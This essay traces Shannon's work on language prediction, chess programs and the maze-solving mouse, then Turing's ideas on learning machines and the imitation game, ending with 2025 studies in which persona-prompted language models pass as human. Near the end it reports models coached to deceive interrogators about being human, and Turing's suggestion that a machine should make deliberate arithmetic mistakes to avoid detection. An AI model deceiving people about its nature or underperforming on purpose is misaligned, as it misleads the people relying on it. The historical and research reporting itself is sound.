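To measure the information in English, Shannon needed to know how predictable the language is. In 1948 he approached this by generating text at random under increasingly strict rules. Letters chosen with equal probability gave gibberish. When each letter depended on the two before it, the results included "demonstures" and "reptagin", which look like English words. When he chose whole words, each depending on the one before, the output included "attack on an English writer that the character of this". The process used only counts of which letters or words follow others.

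Counting becomes impractical for longer stretches of text, so in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) Shannon used people instead. He reasoned that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous unspoken knowledge of its statistics. A volunteer guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, with the space as a 27th letter, and learned the right answer after each guess. In one passage of 129 letters, the volunteer guessed 89 correctly, and most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables.

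In a second version, the volunteer kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon wrote down how many guesses each letter took. In a passage of 102 letters, the first guess was right 79 times. An identical twin of the volunteer, making the same guesses in the same order, could recover the passage from the numbers Shannon wrote down, so they contain as much information as the text.

The guesser's scores only narrow the entropy to a range. Suppose someone guesses the letter on the first attempt 80 per cent of the time and on the second attempt the other 20 per cent. If every letter is an 80:20 choice, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. But the same scores could come from a text in which 60 per cent of the letters are certain and the rest are coin tosses, half of which the guesser gets right on the first attempt. The entropy is then only 0.4 bits per letter. Shannon proved general formulas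 for these upper and lower limits.

For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 fifteen-letter samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the guesser consult tables of letter and word frequencies. In another test, the guesser knew the previous 100 letters and got 80 out of 100 right on the first attempt.

| What the predictor knows | Bits per letter |
|---|---|
| Only that there are 27 symbols | 4.76 |
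| How common each letter is | 4.03 |
| The previous letter | 3.32 |
| The previous two letters | 3.1 |
| The previous 100 letters (human guesser) | 0.6 to 1.3 |

Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter and is roughly 75 per cent redundant. He admitted that his samples were small. The guesser was right on the first try 58 times with five letters known but only 48 times with six, which must be chance, because an extra letter cannot make good prediction harder. The limits also apply to only one kind of prose, and he found that guessers generally scored worse on newspapers, scientific work and poetry.

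Shannon noted that, in principle, a list of the best guesses after every possible sequence of letters could replace the human guesser. For sequences of just ten letters, that list would have about 200 trillion entries. The large language models of 2026 avoid the need for such a list by using a network trained to estimate the probabilities. Their basic training is still to predict the next symbol, usually a word or part of a word. Researchers often score them by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the number of bits per symbol. Shannon's upper limit of 1.3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the guesser were choosing among two and a half equally likely letters. Shannon, however, used prediction to measure English and did not propose it as a way to build a thinking machine.

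### A chess program on paper

Shannon turned to chess. He thought it perhaps "of no practical importance" but a good way into harder problems, because the rules and the goal are exact and the game is neither trivial nor too hard. People also generally believe that good chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they meant by the word. In 1914, Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had already built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a king, but explicit rules exist for that ending.

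In theory every chess position is a win for one side or a draw, and a machine could find out which by following all the possible moves to the end of the game. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, variations. He wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, but his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Looking up the right move in a table is no easier, because there are roughly 10⁴³ positions.

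The machine has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon suggested an evaluation function built from the rules of thumb in chess books:

| Item | Points for each one that White has more than Black |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

Where Black has more, the points reverse sign. Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weaknesses, so they lower their owner's score. If White is a knight ahead, has one more doubled pawn than Black and has 35 possible moves to Black's 25, the score is 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 3.5. The king is worth 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else. Shannon called the smaller weights his own rough estimates.

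The machine chooses the move that scores highest against the opponent's best reply, a rule known as minimax. In Shannon's example White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first. To look further ahead, the machine works back from the last positions to the present one, taking the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White does.

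The chess program Shannon outlined uses a number from −6 to +6 to show what stands on each square. It has ten parts. One makes a move, six list the possible moves for one kind of piece each, one combines the lists, one evaluates a position and one compares the results. Without the last two, the machine can still play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon checkmated this version in four or five moves.

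A type A strategy examines every variation to a fixed depth. At a depth of three moves for each side, it must evaluate about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a very optimistic one microsecond per position. It can also stop in the middle of an exchange. If the last move it considers is White's queen taking Black's queen, White seems to be a queen ahead, even though Black is about to recapture.

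A type B strategy corrects both faults. It follows a line for at least two moves and at most about ten, stopping within that range once the position is quiet, with no check or capture pending. It also drops unpromising moves, and becomes stricter as it looks further ahead. People seem to do something similar. Shannon cited the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud. In one test, the master considered only 44 positions. Shannon thought a computer should calculate more than a person does, because it is fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, and he did not want to "design the strategy in our own image".

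Shannon acknowledged that the machine's main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a second program that would adjust the weights in the evaluation function based on the results of games, though he thought the methods known at the time were not very practical.

Early programs tried both strategies. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describes a type A program at Los Alamos that took 12 minutes to look two moves ahead for each side on a reduced board of 36 squares and beat weak players. A type B program on an IBM 704 played full chess like a passable amateur. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better methods put type A ahead. Most programs now are close to type A with some selection added.

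The basic scheme of Shannon's 1950 paper has lasted. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon’s 1950 chess paper*, a university lecture, still introduces the evaluation function with the same difficulty, that a program usually cannot search to the end of the game. *History of Chess Engines* (2026) finds nearly every major idea of modern engines in the paper, which is a little generous. Shannon did not have alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice. In his own example, once the search has found that the first move guarantees +1 and that one reply to the second leads to −7, it can skip the other replies to the second. Learning also went much further than he suggested. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both its evaluations and its choice of moves by playing against itself.

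### The mouse and the relays under the floor

Shannon's chess program remained on paper, but he did build a machine that learned in a small way. Theseus was a wooden mouse with three wheels, copper whiskers and a bar magnet inside. It ran in a maze of 25 squares, about half the size of a desk top, with aluminium partitions that he could move among 40 slots. Time's *Mouse with a Memory* reported that the brains were under the floor, where a set of relays controlled an electromagnet that pulled the mouse along.

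The relays stored the direction in which the mouse had last left each square. There are four directions, so each square needs two relays, and 25 squares need 50. That agrees with the count in Cyberneticzoo's *1952*, an account of the machine that gives 50 relays for the memory and 40 for controlling the movements. (Shannon put the total at about 110.)

On its first run the mouse moved forward until its whiskers touched a partition, then backed away and tried another direction. If it left a square to the east, met a dead end, came back and left to the north, the relays kept only "north". On a second run the mouse went straight to the goal from any square it had already visited. If Shannon put it somewhere new, it searched until it reached a familiar square and then followed the stored directions, and the relays stored the new part of the route too. If he moved a partition, the mouse tried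 the old path, hit the obstacle and searched again, replacing the old directions with new ones.

Each of the maze's forty slots could hold a partition or be left empty, which allowed about a trillion arrangements, although some of them blocked off the goal. Theseus could adapt to any solvable arrangement, but it could remember only one at a time and could do nothing except solve mazes.

The magazines made Theseus famous as a clever mouse. Sugimoto, in *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine*, reports that Shannon made two such machines and that his employer, Bell Labs, at first regarded them as experiments for telephone switching equipment, especially its memory units. A telephone exchange also has to find a free path through a network and remember it for as long as the call lasts.

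### What was still missing

Shannon's *Computers and Automata* surveyed the whole field for an engineering journal in 1953. He called numerical problems the "bread-and-butter work" of large computers, but he and many others found the prospect of non-numerical work most exciting, from logic and translation to coordinating senses and movements. Most existing examples were single-purpose machines. One had switches for up to seven true-or-false statements and checked all 128 combinations for those that fitted a logical puzzle.

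Another machine, which he designed with his colleague Edward Moore, played the board game Hex, in which players try to join opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. The machine treated the pieces as electric charges and moved at a particular point in the resulting field, which it found with a network of resistors. When it moved first, it won about 70 per cent of its games against people. It evaluated positions well but calculated poorly in the endgame, the reverse of what people expect from a computer. Liversidge tells of a Harvard mathematician who was upset to lose to a Hex machine with a hidden advantage. That machine followed a childishly simple strategy but took an impressively long time to "think".

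Shannon defined learning without reference to a machine's internal workings. By his definition, a machine learns if some measure of its success tends to improve over time in a range of environments, and the broader the range, the greater the learning. Theseus meets this definition for small mazes. Shannon also described several ways a machine might learn to play games better, such as imitating a stronger opponent or analysing its past mistakes, but he compared the subject to the weather, citing Mark Twain's remark that everybody talks about it but nobody does anything about it.

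Shannon thought the differences between brains and computers were more instructive than the similarities. The brain had so many more elements than a computer that he considered reasoning from one to the other almost meaningless. One wrong connection could stop a computer, but the brain worked even though its nerve cells seemed to connect partly at random. He even doubted that single neurons were the right level to study, since perhaps only the statistics of large numbers of them mattered. McCulloch and Pitts had started from the opposite assumption, that the exact wiring determines what a network does.

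The greatest difference between brains and computers was in organisation. The brain largely organises itself, adapts to new situations and finds stored memories by many routes. Digital computers looked like "idiot savants" by comparison. Computers also had almost no contact with the world. The best speech recogniser could recognise the ten spoken digits, and a computer-controlled milling machine at MIT could move its work in three directions, while a person's arms and hands have some sixty independent movements. Shannon later helped with work to narrow this gap. Brooks, in *Interesting Stuff for Download*, lists Shannon and Minsky as advisers on Heinrich Ernst's 1961 thesis, which describes the first computer-controlled robot arm.

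Maurice Wilkes, who had built EDSAC, was gloomier in the same issue of the journal. He pointed out that a programmer who writes a learning program has to foresee, at least roughly, everything the machine can learn. He wanted a program that could be taught things its author had never thought of, and he thought this would take entirely new ideas. Shannon's plan for adjusting the weights in a chess program has the limitation Wilkes described, because it can only change the importance of features the programmer has already chosen.

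### "The Bandwagon"

Shannon was hopeful about machines but became uneasy about what other people did with his theory of communication. Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) reprinted the theory with an essay in which the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that it might also help with the meaning of messages and their effects on people. In December 1953, Fortune ran a long feature on the theory, which *TMI*, a chapter of a Shannon biography, calls the first digestible account for the general public. Researchers applied the theory to psychology, art, music, economics and, according to Liversidge, landscape gardening.

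In March 1956, a few months before the Dartmouth workshop he had helped propose, Shannon published a one-page warning called "The Bandwagon". Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes his complaint that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Shannon added that the theory was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences. He expected some of its ideas to prove useful there, but only after slow work with hypotheses and experiments. For example, researchers would have to test in the laboratory whether people sometimes behave like an ideal decoder.

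This was awkward for anyone who hoped that one science could cover machines, nerves and societies. The entropy formula gives only the number of bits for any source with known probabilities, such as a teleprinter or a nerve. Whether a nerve uses an efficient code and what its signals do to the animal are separate questions, so the formula is not a discovery about nerves, though it is easy to mistake for one. Shannon had deliberately left meaning out of his theory, and Wiener had also declined to apply his own methods to economics.

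Shannon wanted scientists to share ideas across fields, and his own work on relay circuits had applied logic to telephone equipment. In his 1958 article on von Neumann's work, he still counted both the limits of mathematical proof and machines that repair themselves among the problems of automata theory.

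## What did Turing expect computers to become?

Since the 1940s, Turing had been looking for the kind of program Wilkes wanted, one that could learn things its author had not foreseen. He expected computers to alter their own instructions, to learn from teachers much as children do, and eventually to converse well enough to pass for people. He explained why in a 1947 lecture, a 1948 report to his employers and a 1950 philosophical paper.

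### Slaves, masters and pupils

Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, when the ACE was only a design. Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* describes this as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Most of the lecture was practical. Turing expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 human computers, and he thought people elsewhere could use it over a telephone line, with equipment costing a few hundred pounds at most.

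Turing divided the people who would work with the computer into masters and servants. The masters would write its instruction tables, or programs, while the servants would feed it cards, collect data and repair faults. He expected the computer to take over both jobs in time. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The computer could also replace the masters, because once any technique became routine, somebody could write a table that made the computer carry it out. Turing thought the masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". He also expected machines to do more and more mathematics, leaving people with philosophical questions about what is possible in principle.

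By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, but people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of the changes. The programmers, whom Turing called "masters", have therefore handed over much of the writing but still direct most of the work. Turing's expectation has held up well in mathematics. An OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

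Turing said that engineers intended, for the time being, to treat the machines "as slaves" and give them only jobs that somebody had thought out in detail, but he saw no need for this to last. A stored program can change its own instructions. After a long run, the instructions might have altered "out of all recognition" and still give useful results, perhaps much more efficiently than before. Nobody would have foreseen these changes when the machine started, just as a teacher does not foresee what a good pupil will add. Turing felt that one would then have to regard the machine as showing intelligence.

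Turing thought it would probably be quite easy to write instruction tables that would let the ACE beat an average chess player, but he did not consider such a victory very significant. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He admitted that letting the machine alter its own instructions was only a small step toward this, since it would also need some way to tell good changes from bad ones.

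The main obstacle was memory. A fast machine with little storage can do only fairly trivial things. The ACE was planned to have 200 tubes of mercury holding 1,024 binary digits each, and Turing compared this memory to a minnow's. The table gives figures from his three texts.

| Memory | Binary digits |
|---|---|
| Manchester Baby, July 1948 | 1,100 |
| Manchester computer, 1950 | about 165,000 |
| ACE, as planned in 1947 | about 200,000 |
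| Enough for real progress in a limited field such as chess (1947 guess) | a few million |
| Enough to imitate a person in conversation (1950 guess) | 10⁹ |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Human brain (1947 guess) | about 10¹⁰ |

He set the target so far below the brain's capacity because he believed the brain uses most of its memory for visual impressions.

### Why an intelligent machine must make mistakes

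In 1936 Turing had proved that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every formula, whether it is provable. This seemed to count against his view that machines could think, because a machine that must never be wrong will sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician could look for new methods and ought eventually to reach an answer.

Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, because people forgive mathematicians who blunder when trying new methods and let them try again. If the machine may also give an occasional wrong answer, the theorems do not limit how much intelligence it can show. He concluded that if people expect a machine to be infallible, it "cannot also be intelligent". He had already written in his design for the ACE that the machine might display intelligence at the risk of occasional serious mistakes.

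The 1948 report illustrates this with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. Told to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, he wrote down 483 at once, because the fourteen numbers rise in equal steps and average 34½. The teacher might then set several more such sums, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. Gauss might use the same shortcut without noticing that the ninth number is 112 instead of 111, and his answer would be off by 1. Less intelligent children, adding one number at a time, would probably not make that mistake.

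This answers the objection without showing that a machine can find new methods. In 1950 Turing added that nobody had proved the human mind free of similar limits. A person can ask one particular machine a question it must get wrong, but cannot outdo all machines at once. The philosopher John Lucas revived the objection in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose did so again later.

### Networks wired at random

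Turing spent the year from autumn 1947 on leave in Cambridge, working on how a machine could learn. In the resulting report, *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), he first considered replacing a whole man part by part, with television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. He thought the machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, seriously endangering the public, and would still have no contact with "food, sex, sport". He preferred to start with a brain that had almost no body and could work on games, languages, translation, codebreaking or mathematics. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive of these, but that it depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible.

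Turing reasoned that people learn their skills rather than being born with them. French and English speakers differ because of their training, not because the language areas of their brains developed differently. A baby's cortex, the outer part of the brain, might therefore be what he called an unorganised machine. This is a network with largely random connections that training turns into something useful. A random network would also need fewer genetic instructions than a carefully wired one.

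In the simplest version of Turing's network, each unit has two inputs from other units chosen at random. Its output is 0 if both inputs were 1 at the previous moment, and 1 otherwise. His five-unit example began to alternate between two patterns after three moments. Any such network must eventually repeat itself, because *N* units have only 2ᴺ possible patterns, or 32 for five units.

A second version has a switch on every connection. One setting reverses the signal, and another replaces it with a constant 1, which in effect cuts the connection. By setting the switches from outside, a teacher could open some paths and close others. Turing claimed that a large enough network of this kind could do any job and even become a universal machine. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, points out that the claim is false as it stands, since this network cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs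 is on. Putting two switches in a row on each connection solves the problem, because two reversals restore the signal.

McCulloch and Pitts had kept the connections in their networks fixed and mentioned learning only briefly. As far as Copeland knows, Turing was the first to consider building a computer by training a random network of simple units.

### Training by pleasure and pain

Setting every switch by hand is not much like teaching a child, so Turing tried to train a machine, which he called the P-type, with two signals, pleasure and pain. The machine is always in one of several numbered situations. In each, it performs an action and then chooses 0 or 1, which determines the next situation. In a machine with five situations, for example, the situation after *s* is the remainder when 2*s* (for choice 0) or 2*s* + 1 (for choice 1) is divided by 5, with a remainder of zero meaning situation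 5.

| Situation | Action | Choice 0 leads to | Choice 1 leads to | What makes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 3 | Training |
| 2 | B, and store 1 in memory | 4 | 5 | Training |
| 3 | B | 1 | 2 | Training |
| 4 | A, and store 0 in memory | 3 | 4 | A signal from the teacher |
| 5 | C | 5 | 1 | The stored digit |

At first the choices for situations 1, 2 and 3 are blank. When the machine reaches a blank, it chooses at random and records the choice as tentative. It repeats that choice whenever it returns to the same situation. Pain erases all the tentative choices, and pleasure makes them permanent. Turing worked through a short run, starting in situation 3.

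| Moment | Situation | Action | What decides | Choice | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | B | Chance | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | Chance | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | B | Pencilled choice | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | A | Pencilled choice | 1 | 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 3, 1, 3 | B, A, B | Pencilled choices | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 1 |
| 8, after pain | 1 | A | Chance | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | B | Chance | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | A | Signal | 1 | 4 |
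| 11 | 4 | A | Signal | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | A | Signal | 0 | 3 |
| 13 | 3 | B | Chance | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 2 | B | Pencilled choice | 0 | 4 |

The machine soon began repeating B and A. One pain signal broke the cycle, because it erased both choices and the machine then happened to choose differently. By moment 14 the teacher could control it with the ordinary signal alone. If the signal stays at 1, the machine repeats A, and if it stays at 0, the machine repeats B, B, A. Pleasure at moment 7 would have made the first cycle permanent, because pain does not erase choices that pleasure has inked.

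Working on paper, Turing also trained a much larger P-type machine, with about 1,000 situations and an external memory, until it became a universal machine. He called his method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not much like teaching a child. He first applied continuous pain, so that no choice could settle, and watched thousands of actions until he could work out the machine's hidden table. He then calculated which choices he wanted before using pain and pleasure to set them.

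Turing had hoped the machine would build new skills out of old ones, for example by using addition when it learned to multiply, but he could not do experiments on a large enough scale. He planned to program both the machine and its teacher on an electronic computer, let them run, and then break in like an "inspector of schools" to check on progress. Copeland thinks he never did so. Once Turing had a computer at Manchester, he used it to study biological growth.

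### Two routes, and thinking as search

Turing thought intelligence required initiative as well as discipline. A universal machine has perfect discipline, because it will obey any order in a suitable language. He suggested two ways to give a machine initiative. One was to start with an ordinary computer, program it to do every kind of job, and gradually let it make more decisions, until its behaviour followed from a few general principles. The other was to start with an unorganised machine and train it for discipline and initiative together. He recommended trying both.

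Turing's account of initiative centred on search. Many problems have the form "find a number *n* such that …", including writing a program, because one can number all possible programs. Trying the numbers in order is hopeless, as he expected the number of a useful program to lie between 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which has 302 decimal digits, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. He suggested instead giving the machine a system of logic and having it search for a proof that some particular program would do the job.

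Turing also described evolution as a search, for combinations of genes that survive, and took its success as some confirmation that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search". He described a third, cultural search, in which people spend about twenty years learning the techniques of others and may then add a few discoveries of their own. On this view, one should not expect a machine to discover much alone, since people don't either.

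Turing liked to include some randomness in a search. In 1950 he gave the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or try numbers at random. Counting is faster here, since it reaches the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while random guesses would need about 150 on average. But Turing pictured learning as a search where random guessing does better, because there are many solutions and a systematic search might begin with a long stretch that has none.

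### "A schoolboy's essay"

The National Physical Laboratory had agreed to let Turing spend a year on this research. Its director, Darwin, wrote in July 1947 that the ACE so far matched only the lower parts of the brain, and that Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn by experience. Darwin thought such theoretical work "better done away from here".

Turing had already resigned to join Manchester University by the time he finished the report in the summer of 1948. He worried about how his former superiors would receive it, and told a friend it was "a bit thin for a year's time off". Darwin called it a "schoolboy's essay" and thought it unsuitable for publication. It first appeared in print in 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death.

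Copeland regards the report as the first manifesto of artificial intelligence. Because nobody published it, other researchers had to reinvent several of its ideas. Darwin was responsible for a computer that was badly behind schedule, and the report did not help him finish it. But he cannot have been surprised by the report's subject, which he had described in a letter a year earlier.

### The imitation game

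At the end of the 1948 report, Turing argued that whether something is called intelligent depends partly on the observer, and that people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour are less tempted to call it intelligent. He described a small experiment with a "paper machine", a set of written chess rules that somebody carries out by hand. A poor chess player in another room plays against either this machine or another poor player. Turing had tried something similar, and thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent they were facing.

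Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he replaced chess with conversation. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game instead. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator asks typed questions to find out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

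Later in Turing's paper, a man takes the woman's part in the game, so it is unclear whether the machine must pass for a woman or for any human being. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four versions of the game and concludes that Turing was varying the conditions of a thought experiment, as physicists do, rather than designing a laboratory test, which explains why he described the game loosely. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment.

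Turing gives sample questions and answers. The witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It pauses for about thirty seconds when asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, then answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

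Copeland points out that Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, not the definition people often take it for, and allowed that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and fail. Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass without thinking, by looking up every reply in a complete dictionary of possible conversations. Copeland answers that no such dictionary could exist in the real world. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, there are about 10³⁰¹ plausible English texts of 1,000 letters. This is a good answer if Turing wanted a practical test, though an imaginary counterexample would be enough to refute a definition.

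Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling computer from human after five minutes. He also thought that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

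### Raising a child machine

Turing could write about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, just enough for the program if they never threw anything away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed imitating a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This resembles evolution, but should be faster because the experimenter can look for the cause of a weakness instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

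By now Turing thought reward and punishment could be only part of the teaching. If the teacher uses nothing else, each reward or punishment gives the pupil at most one bit of information. Even at one bit per letter, a poem of 1,000 letters would take about 1,000 of them, and Turing remarked that a child taught this way would end up "very sore indeed". He concluded that the teacher also needed an unemotional channel, such as a simple language for giving orders. He said he had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method "too unorthodox" to count as a real success. Copeland thinks he meant the P-type machine.

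In a talk from about 1951, which ended with the prospect of machines taking control, Turing sketched how a more advanced machine pupil might work. It would keep a list of everything said to it and every move it had made in games, with indexes of words and of patterns on the board. When it had to make a decision, it would look up similar situations and favour whatever had turned out well. Later it might improve the indexes. Its teacher would be a schoolmaster who didn't know in detail how it worked, because Turing thought it would be cheating for the builder to choose lessons that simply put together a structure planned in advance.

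### Hartree, Lovelace and the "electronic brain"

The physicist Douglas Hartree, an early expert on computing machines, disliked the phrase "electronic brain". In November 1946 he wrote to *The Times* that the new machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". In a 1949 book he supported this by quoting Ada Lovelace's description of Babbage's Analytical Engine, an unfinished mechanical computer. She wrote in the 1840s that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Gonçalves thinks that Hartree took her words out of their historical context.

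Turing and Hartree disagreed less than it may appear. Hartree also wrote that a machine that "thinks for itself" might be possible, but that the existing machines did not seem to have this property. Turing said he thoroughly agreed, and added that Lovelace had lacked the evidence to expect more. The Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that learns. Turing also noted that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only".

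Turing had several replies to the claim that a machine can never do anything new. One was that computers often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He did not expect this to silence critics, and it should not, because a machine that does nothing new can still surprise a careless user. A better reply was that people do not see all the consequences of a fact at once, so working them out can produce something new. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier ones.

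Turing's main answer was that machines could learn. A person's original work may also grow out of what teachers taught them. The teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it, whereas an ordinary programmer tries to have a clear picture of every step. Hartree was right about the machines of 1946, but that did not settle what a machine could do after years of training.

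### A sonnet written from feeling

Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon at Manchester, made a different objection in a June 1949 lecture. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. *The Times* reported the lecture and the next day quoted Turing's response that a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine".

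In 1950 Turing replied to Jefferson more seriously. He argued that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, as the strictest version of Jefferson's view holds, then the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. People avoid this difficulty through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing then imagined an interrogator asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan. The interrogator suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Examiners use such questions to find out whether a student has understood something or merely memorised it.

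A machine's ability to discuss scansion well is good evidence of understanding, but Jefferson had asked about feeling, and such a machine might feel nothing. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious, and said only that the mystery need not be solved before answering the question he had posed. Jefferson could reasonably have replied that Turing had replaced his question with an easier one.

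According to Gonçalves, Turing designed much of the imitation game as a response to critics in Manchester. Jefferson had imagined that a real tortoise placed beside a mechanical one would soon find it "a disappointing mate". Gonçalves suggests that this inspired both the side-by-side comparison and the man imitating a woman. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had dismissed chess as a test because its rules are explicit, which may explain why Turing changed to conversation. Turing took part in two seminars with both men in late 1949 and marked passages in his copy of Jefferson's lecture, which is consistent with this account. But in 1948 he had already called language the most impressive field for a machine to work in.

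Turing replied to several other objections in the same paper.

| Objection | Turing's reply |
|---|---|
| Only beings with immortal souls can think | God could give a machine a soul |
| Thinking machines would be too dreadful | This calls for consolation, not refutation |
| A machine could never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream | People are generalising from the limited machines they have seen |
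| Nerves work continuously and computers do not | A computer can still give the right sort of answer, as when it imitates an analogue machine's slightly inaccurate value for π |
| No set of rules covers everything people do | People may still follow laws of nature that nobody has found |
| Some people are telepathic | Put the players in a "telepathy-proof room" |

He was serious about telepathy. He found the statistical evidence for it "overwhelming", and thought this one of the stronger objections.

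### The game in 2025 and 2026

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-player game with 126 students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games. Some of the language models received a "persona" prompt to act as an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not know very much. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

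| Machine | Chosen as the human by students | By online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing's forecast requires interrogators to choose the machine as the human at least 30 per cent of the time. Both models with a persona easily exceeded this, about 25 years later than he predicted, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 far more often than the real person. Without a persona, the same two models exceeded 30 per cent online but not among the students. ELIZA reached 27 per cent online, which suggests that 30 per cent is easy to reach in a five-minute chat. The forecast was not a pass mark, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues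 (2026) also point out in *Who are you?*. Jones and Bergen used the stricter standard that interrogators should do no better than chance.

Turing's estimate of storage was much too low for these machines. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers. Storing them at even eight binary digits each takes over 3 × 10¹² digits, more than 3,000 times what he thought necessary. In 1948 he was also too pessimistic about learning language without a body, since these models learned from text and from feedback on their answers.

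The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the machine's instructions. Not knowing something was a good sign that a respondent was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems, and intelligence only indirectly.

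Before this experiment, Gonçalves had argued that nobody had ever run a real Turing test, because a valid player must learn from experience and not receive special preparation for the game. The persona prompt is special preparation. But in his 1950 paper Turing described a machine "programmed for playing the game" that would make deliberate mistakes, so he did not rule out all coaching. His complaint about cheating concerned machines whose teachers had secretly built in the result.

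A longer game may be harder for the machine. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, also had men imitate women, and did not limit the game to five minutes. Only one participant mistook the language model for the human, and people needed more than five minutes to decide. The researchers suggest that short time limits explain the positive results in other studies. The model could also explain the difference, since they used the older GPT-4.

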